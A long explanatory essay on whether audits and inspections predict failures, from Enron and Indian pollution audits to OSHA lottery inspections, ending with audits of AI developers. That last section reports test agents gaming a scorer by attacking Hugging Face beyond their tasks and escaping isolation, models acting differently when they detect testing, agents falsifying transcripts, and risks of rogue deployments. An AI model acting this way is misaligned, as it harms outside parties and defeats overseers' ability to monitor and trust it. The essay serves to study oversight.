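Companies also pay private firms to audit their accounts. The best-known failure of such an audit was at Enron, a Houston energy trading company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

In February 2001, Andersen gave Enron's 2000 accounts a clean opinion, stating that they fairly presented the company's finances in all material respects. It also endorsed the managers' statement that Enron's internal controls gave reasonable assurance of reliable accounts. In November, Enron admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. Much of the problem lay in partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, some of them run by its finance director.

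Andersen knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In 1999, its lead partner for Enron told the board's audit committee that many of the company's practices pushed the limits. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed their concerns about Enron, including its finance director's conflict of interest, and decided to keep it as a client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron after the company complained. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had also withheld a side agreement from the firm that would have changed how Enron had to account for one of the partnerships.

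Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. According to a note of the partners' meeting, the total could reach $100 million a year. Critics plausibly concluded that Andersen was afraid to lose its consulting fees, but the audit fee alone gave it a strong reason to keep the client, so banning consulting would have removed only part of the conflict. A committee of Enron's board found that Enron had also paid Andersen $5.7 million for advice on some of the partnerships. Andersen was therefore auditing arrangements it had helped to design, which would have been a conflict even if the fee had been small.

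Even an honest clean opinion covers less than many investors assume. The auditor gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, not that the business is well run or its shares are a good investment. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank collapsed. Readers could see the danger in the accounts, though not in the opinion, because the accounts disclosed that the bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital.

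### Going-concern warnings and reports on controls

American auditors must also consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for about a year after the date of its accounts. If so, they add a going-concern warning, the part of a company audit closest to a forecast of failure.

Elizabeth Carson and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013 and found that, in the United States, roughly 40–50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report, and roughly 80–90% of companies that received a warning did not fail in the following year. Audit warnings therefore missed a larger share of failures than bank ratings did in the last year before failure, although bank examiners had the advantage of belonging to the same system that closed the banks.

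A going-concern warning can also help cause the failure it predicts, because lenders and suppliers who read it may refuse further credit. A poor confidential bank rating is more likely to help prevent failure, because it gives managers time to repair the bank before depositors hear about the problem. These effects make auditors look better at forecasting failures than they are and bank examiners look worse.

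After Enron, auditors became more willing to warn that a company might fail. Marshall Geiger and colleagues found that bankrupt companies were more likely to have received a going-concern warning if the audit report came after December 2001. Auditors facing public criticism had reason to warn on weaker evidence, which lets them identify more failures in advance but usually also produces more false alarms.

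Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also requires managers at listed companies to assess and report on internal controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor must give an opinion on those controls too. These assessments are the closest equivalent in finance to a management-system audit, and they can be compared with a measurable outcome, whether companies have to correct their published accounts.

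Sarah Rice and David Weber tested companies' reports on their internal controls in 2012. They studied companies that had corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, and checked what they had said while the accounts were still wrong. Only about a third had reported the weakness. The others had told investors that their controls were effective. The study covered only companies that later made corrections, so it can't measure how often a reported weakness was a false alarm. It may also miss companies whose auditors found a weakness early enough to prevent an error.

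Audits of financial controls gave less warning of accounting errors than one might expect, even though auditors were examining the controls most directly related to those errors. For bank failures, where the data are best, the value of a warning depends mostly on timing. An insurer covering a bank for one year could rely heavily on a recent rating. A lender committing money for five years should first estimate the risk of failure from how fast the bank has been growing and what it has been lending for, then use the rating to adjust that estimate.

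## Experiments on auditors and inspections

Experiments can test whether auditors report differently when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays them, which a single case like Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron can't show. Researchers change who hires the auditor at some companies, leave the arrangement alone at others, and compare the two groups. Economists have done this with pollution auditors in India. American safety regulators have also chosen workplaces for inspection by lottery, which lets researchers compare those workplaces with ones that weren't chosen.

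### What random assignment adds

If a lottery decides which plants get a new kind of audit, the plants that get it and those that don't will include roughly similar shares of careful and careless plants. If the two groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the audit must be the cause. Matching plants on recorded characteristics cannot guarantee that the groups are balanced in this way.

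*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress, shows how a comparison without random assignment can make a useless safety programme look effective. The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognises companies with good safety programmes, but only if their injury rate is below their industry's average. Suppose 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later some of the companies will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Members will then have low injury rates that fell after they adopted the methods, so even a before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the programme.

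Random assignment can also isolate the effect of one feature of an audit, such as who pays for it, while the standard and the type of plant stay the same. Comparisons of certified with uncertified companies cannot separate the effects of the certificate's different features.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

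Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a reform at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the reformed scheme in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
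- **Payment:** a central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Repeat measurement:** engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

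Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the ordinary scheme, where auditors were not expecting it. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The researchers concluded that auditors had invented figures just below the limit, which would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

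The table covers all the pollutants together and uses the study's published estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false passes. Under the ordinary scheme, auditors reported 15% of readings as violations when the true share was about 44%, so they correctly reported at most about 35% of the violations. By the same calculation, they correctly reported at most about 86% under the reform.

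Some audit firms worked under both schemes at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed scheme than at their other plants. The reform therefore changed how these firms reported, rather than only attracting honest firms, and a customer could not have judged a report's honesty from the audit firm's name.

### Whether the plants polluted less

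About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Readings in the reformed group were 0.21 standard deviations lower, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extreme readings in the ordinary group made the average effect larger. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

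The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them were still above the limit. They also faced the greatest risk of penalties from an honest report. When government inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power or water over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

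Accurate reports thus changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely. At Upper Big Branch, inspectors also reported serious violations accurately, but the mine's owner could delay the consequences for years.

About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially polluting plants in the ordinary scheme were among them. A regulator that studies only the reports it receives may therefore miss the worst polluters, even if every auditor is honest.

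### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also argue that some would do little alone. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could collect a higher fee without doing more work. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still get more business.

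The evidence about individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. But the timing of the bonuses was not randomized, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the ordinary scheme also became more accurate after the engineers had checked one of their plants.

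The trial doesn't show, for example, that central payment would work alone. It also suggests that compulsory rotation is a weak remedy by itself, since Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant. A new auditor who hopes for repeat business has much the same reason to be lenient as the old one.

The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and engineers might eventually collude. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

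### Random inspections in California

Inspectors often go where accidents have just happened, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year with or without a visit, so a fall in injuries after an inspection may not be due to the inspection. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen.

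Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% more. The benefit seemed to last for at least five years. The larger fall in costs suggests that inspections prevented some serious injuries as well as minor ones, though a few expensive claims can strongly affect the total. The researchers used insurance claims instead of the companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to increase injuries.

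Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment was 2.7% higher at inspected companies, with a plausible range from 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The sales estimate is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of about 8%.

The regulator chose the inspected companies by lottery, but the study was not quite a randomised trial. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the paper, the researchers did not know which other companies had been in the draw, so they had to find comparison companies by matching. The department rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

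### A larger lottery across the United States

OSHA later provided a better test. Each year it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office couldn't inspect all of those in its area, software randomly chose which ones to inspect, leaving the rest as a true control group. The same three researchers studied 13,251 workplaces from the 2001 to 2010 lists, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study.

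Workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counting the year of the inspection and the three years after it. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The researchers had committed to this test in advance, which makes the result more trustworthy than one they might have chosen from many. They again found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

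The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection because some workplaces chosen in the lottery were not inspected and some of the others were. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Their appendix reports that four years after the lottery year, OSHA had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, so a simple comparison of the groups shows only about half of the effect.

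This trial relied on injuries that workplaces reported themselves. Johnson and colleagues note that an inspection could raise the number of reported injuries if the company kept better records afterward, or lower it if the company hid injuries to avoid another visit. They focused on injuries that kept people off work because employers report those more reliably.

The researchers also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where their model predicted inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many. For common injuries, then, accurately predicting where they will occur is also a good way to choose which workplaces to inspect.

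### Auditor training, repeat visits and payment

Companies that buy clothes, toys and other goods from overseas factories often commission audits of working conditions there. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarise their analysis of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations in the following situations:

- the audit team had visited the supplier before;
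- the team had less experience or training;
- every member of the team was a man;
- the supplier, and not the buyer, paid for the audit.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a post about the same research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, while those with higher academic qualifications did not. It also presents the result for repeat visits as support for rotating auditors.

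These auditors were not randomly assigned to factories, so other explanations are possible. A team may find fewer violations on its second visit because the factory fixed the faults found on the first. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be unusually confident of passing. The number of violations is also an imperfect measure of audit quality, because an auditor can raise it by recording trivial faults. The Gujarat trial makes the finding about payment more convincing, because the same audit firms reported differently there depending on who hired and paid them.

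Food safety inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, probably because they were getting tired. A site inspected late in the day may therefore look slightly better than it is.

### Announced and unannounced visits

A Danish trial found little difference between hospitals that knew when surveyors were coming and those that did not. Advance notice seems to affect restaurants more. In 2010, the Salt Lake Valley health department in Utah randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and others to the usual unannounced ones. In the announced group, the odds of a violation fell by 89% for personal hygiene and by 81% for dirty equipment. The unannounced group showed no significant change.

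These restaurants may have learned better habits by preparing for the inspection, or they may have just cleaned up for the day. Evidence from southern Nevada at least partly supports the second explanation. When inspectors visited several restaurants in the same building, the first one had little warning, while the others could see the inspectors coming. The same restaurant received about 21% more penalty points when it was inspected first than when inspectors had already visited a neighbour. Most of the difference came from faults that staff can fix quickly.

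Auditors who have announced their visit to an industrial site should put little weight on tidy walkways and fully signed records, because these are much easier to put right in a week than a corroded pipe or a shortage of trained operators.

### How far these results reach

The Gujarat reform depended on engineers being able to repeat an auditor's chimney reading and tell when it was wrong. The quality of safety management is much harder to check this way, because even experienced auditors often rate the same workplace differently. Paying auditors to agree with a second team would partly reward luck, and might encourage them to give conventional ratings.

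A second team could still repeat parts of a management-system audit. It could test the same shutdown valves, recount overdue maintenance jobs, or draw another twenty files from the register of plant modifications. A company could do this for a random fifth of its audits, as in Gujarat, to identify careless auditors without waiting for an accident.

The reform also addresses only audits that fail because auditors report less than they know or could easily find out. It would not have helped auditors at Deepwater Horizon foresee later decisions about the Macondo well, and there is no sign that the team that praised Esso's management at Longford was lying.

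The American trials mainly provide evidence about inspections. OSHA's inspectors walk through a workplace looking for hazards, then discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the employer's safety system. The trials cannot show whether the walkthrough or the discussion prevented the injuries.

We would learn little about disasters even from a lottery on this scale. Suppose OSHA's 13,251 workplaces had been major-hazard sites, with major accidents at the European rate of 0.2% of sites a year, and inspections reduced those accidents by 9%. Detecting the reduction reliably would require about 3,500 accidents, and these sites would take about 130 years to have that many.

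None of these trials tested whether sites that pass go on to have fewer accidents than sites that fail. Random inspections would suit such a test because the regulator would not have picked the workplaces for their recent accidents. Researchers could compare later injuries at workplaces where inspectors found few violations and workplaces where they found many, after adjusting for past injuries. Repairs made after the inspections would make any difference harder to detect.

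## What the evidence supports when the organisation audited is an AI developer

OSHA could run its lottery because it had more than 13,000 dangerous workplaces on its lists. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and none has yet had the kind of catastrophe that auditors most want to prevent. Researchers therefore can't compare catastrophe rates at developers with good and bad audit results, but they can study smaller failures, including several serious ones from 2026.

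### Who audits AI developers, and what they check

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what protections those abilities would require. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes reviews in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already committed to commissioning them. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework would reduce the risks enough. A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance review by following it, much as a company with a high injury rate can hold an ISO 45001 certificate.

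In September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". That is closer to a compliance review than an adequacy review, because a control can operate as intended and still be too weak. In December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls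 a month later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, in the newsletter secureainow, no US federal framework requires independent assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. A 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice recommended only that companies assess their own adherence to their frameworks.

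Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

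| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
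| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Most of these assessments examine models and the tests that developers run on them, such as alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main subject of a management-system audit.

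The terms are also narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

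Dividing the work between assessors also has a drawback. Unless one of OpenAI's assessors can read everyone's findings, each could end up with only part of the evidence, as the organisations that checked Deepwater Horizon did.

### Why catastrophes cannot validate an audit

Suppose ten developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at each developer is:

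3 ÷ (10 × 10) = 3%

That bound is high. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of a catastrophe at one or more of the ten developers in the next year would be:

1 − e^(−10 × 0.03) ≈ 26%

Even if ten AI developers went a decade without a catastrophe, that record would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the industry each year. To lower the upper bound on annual risk to 0.1% per developer, the same ten companies would need 300 years without one.

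The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the risk stays constant and that the developers are independent. Models at the end of the decade would be far more capable than those at the start, so results from the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw at one may exist at several others.

An audit score would be even harder to test. Without a catastrophe, nobody can calculate the audit's sensitivity, because there is no affected developer whose earlier score could be checked. Suppose half the developers fail their audits and every catastrophe happens at one of those. After five catastrophes, a split this uneven, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 6% of the time, so researchers would need a sixth to get below the usual 5% threshold. If developers that passed instead had half the risk of those that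 failed, researchers would need about 68 catastrophes.

### Similarities with older industries

Evaluators of AI developers depend on the companies they assess, often for access rather than fees. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns an incident at OpenAI, the investigators report that they took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. They also acknowledge that METR needs good working relationships with developers and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A central fund and random assignment, as in the Gujarat trial, would make auditors less dependent on fees, but an evaluator who could lose access after a harsh report would still have a reason to be lenient.

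Some evaluators have larger commercial interests. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. That rule wouldn't cover an evaluator that hopes the company will buy it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that the field still needs a viable business model.

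Production pressure is likely at AI developers, though the public evidence for it is weaker than it was for Texas City, where investigators had budgets and internal emails. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations.

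Employees may also be afraid to speak, as many were at Texas City and on Transocean's rigs. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Even if OpenAI's account is right, assessors who rely on interviews there will probably learn less than before.

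According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Like a low injury rate, a good result on such a test can be falsely reassuring, because it provides little evidence about what earlier versions might do inside the company. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the 2026 incidents support it.

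It is harder to say whether developers leave audit findings open for years, as BP did, because outsiders rarely see a list of findings that shows when the company fixed each one. The accord's new board committees could fill this gap by publishing the number of overdue findings.

### Differences from older industries

Hazards at an AI developer change faster than at a refinery. METR assessed four developers between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and expected the danger it described to grow substantially within months. Bank ratings lost their advantage over public accounts within about six months, although a bank's loans change slowly compared with AI models. An audit opinion on a developer should therefore name the models it covers and expire when the company starts using a much more capable one. A certificate that lasted three years, as ISO certificates do, would be close to meaningless.

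Auditors also have no settled good practice to compare a developer with. An engineer can check a relief valve against codes based on decades of accidents. An AI auditor can establish that a company monitors its models, but no code specifies what share of misbehaviour the monitoring must catch. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but without them two developers could satisfy the accord with audits of very different quality.

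The most unusual difference is that an AI model may change its behaviour when tested, whereas a corroded pipe stays just as thin during an inspection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was in a test and decided against misbehaving. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that models can distort results by underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities or by acting more cooperatively than they otherwise would.

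Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it, so the awareness was changing the results. Hospital staff also did slightly better during accreditation surveys, but a hospital inspector could at least check death rates for the rest of the year. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internal workings.

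Auditors at an AI company can often repeat an experiment if they doubt its result, which gives them an advantage over auditors in hazardous industries. Developers can record nearly everything their models do and run the same test thousands of times.

### The 2026 incidents as precursor events

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. Agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

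Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the activities leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions.

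The attack led to a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour by models, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro.

The Hugging Face attack is a fairly good precursor of one feared disaster, in which agents act on a large scale without human permission. A developer would have to isolate its agents, notice when they misbehave and stop them quickly to prevent this, and each of these defences failed or worked too slowly in July. The attack is a much worse precursor of other disasters, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a biological weapon, because the controls against that are mostly different.

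The attack doesn't show how likely such events are to grow into a disaster, even of the kind it resembles. These agents were pursuing a test score, and most of the activity ended when their runs stopped. A more capable group with a longer-term aim might have tried to keep running. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

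There may already be enough incidents for statistical analysis. California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI. If that number is right, a single developer has had more than the 68 incidents needed for a simple comparison. But the total depends heavily on how an incident is defined. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, as five, since agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms, or as 700, one per agent.

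How readily people report incidents matters as much as how incidents are defined. The admissions after the attack may partly reflect a greater willingness to report, as the rise in reported near misses after deaths in American mines probably did. A developer that discloses many incidents may be less safe than its competitors, or it may just be looking harder for problems.

### What reviewers had said beforehand

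Four months before the attack, METR had examined almost the same danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to stop. It also found weaknesses in monitoring, according to secureainow.

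The warning was accurate about the type of hazard, the likely scale and the trend. By that standard, METR did better than the auditors who praised Esso's management at Longford. But the warning had two weaknesses as a forecast.

The conclusion covered all four companies, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. An insurer could not have used the report to decide that OpenAI was a worse risk than Meta. Similarly, the Baker panel's finding of process safety deficiencies at all five of BP's US refineries could not have shown an insurer which refinery was the worse risk.

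METR also gave no probability. A statement that an incident is plausible is consistent with one happening or not happening that year, so the attack in July does little to confirm it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence. If the danger METR described in spring still surprised one of its own researchers in summer, the report left a lot of room for different expectations.

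Earlier reviews were mostly narrower. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes assessments of particular OpenAI models before release and a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. These could help a reader judge a model or a company's reasoning about it, but they did not test whether the company would notice hundreds of agents working together.

METR discloses how the companies could have influenced its 2026 report. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. METR also let them remove details, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. But if the company with the worst results can withdraw unannounced, published reviews will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. Polluting plants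 in Gujarat that filed no audit report had a similar effect on the regulator's records.

### Workable check or false assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the most developed case for audits as a workable check. It proposes outside verification of developers' safety claims, with secure access to confidential information and continuous monitoring. It also proposes graded assurance levels, which would show what a reader must assume to trust an audit. For example, a reader of a low-level audit might have to assume that the company gave the auditors complete records. But it reports that most current assessments rely on public information, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest.

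Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can review confidential material and publish only their conclusion, and can spread specialised knowledge across several developers. It concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

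Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (October 2026) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. But John Strand, who owns another security company, told the magazine that METR's access to Anthropic was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

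METR's experience in July partly supports Krell. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified, whereas at a refinery only people can falsify the records.

A small team can still learn a lot about common faults by sampling. If six people read 300 randomly chosen agent runs and find no serious misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of runs contain any they would recognise. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and 1% of 30,000 is 300, so the sample could easily miss a group large enough to cause serious harm.

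At Davis-Besse, a resident inspector knew of a warning sign but trusted the plant's staff, so more auditors might not have solved the problem. Evaluators embedded in a company get better information, but they may come to share its assumptions. Rotating them would reduce that risk but lose some expertise.

The two sides disagree more about whether a weak audit beats having none than about today's audits. Krell himself says he would rather have METR's access than not. The answer depends on how people use a favourable report. Even a weak audit reduces risk if the company fixes the faults its auditors find and changes nothing else, but it could increase risk if directors approve a riskier release because the auditors were satisfied. Desai also worries that customers might mistake a narrow favourable finding for a general endorsement.

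Scope statements reduce this danger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who read more than the conclusion will then know what Apollo could not examine.

### A study that could test these audits

Researchers could start measuring how well AI audits predict safety outcomes without waiting for a catastrophe. They would need to test audit results against failures of particular controls, and the first audits under the accord are a good opportunity to do this.

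The auditors would score each control separately, such as the isolation of test environments, the monitoring of agents and the speed of emergency response. A second team would score some of the controls independently, because experienced safety auditors often disagree. Both teams would lodge their scores with an outside body before the outcomes were known, so that auditors could not claim after an incident that they had predicted it. Each score should include a probability, such as a 10% chance that the control will fail in the next quarter, so that researchers can tell whether the auditors are systematically too optimistic. The auditors would also score management separately, so that researchers could test whether that score helps predict failures beyond what the technical scores already predict. Bank management ratings have not clearly added this kind of information.

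All the developers would have to use the same definition of a failure. They could count each control that fails in an event once, however many agents are involved, and grade the failure by whether the agents stayed inside the test environment, reached the company's other systems, or reached an outside organisation. Companies would also report their number of agent runs, since a company with ten times as many will have more incidents at the same level of safety. Incidents that outsiders discover first, as Hugging Face did, would help reveal companies that under-report.

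Suppose auditors score 12 controls at each of ten developers every quarter for two years. That makes 960 scores. If they rate half the controls weak, and weak controls fail in 10% of quarters and strong ones in 5%, the expected number of failures is:

(480 × 0.10) + (480 × 0.05) = 72

This is just above the 68 needed to detect a halving of the failure rate. The rates are invented, and failures at one developer often have common causes, so the study might need twice as many. Even then, the study would take about four years rather than centuries.

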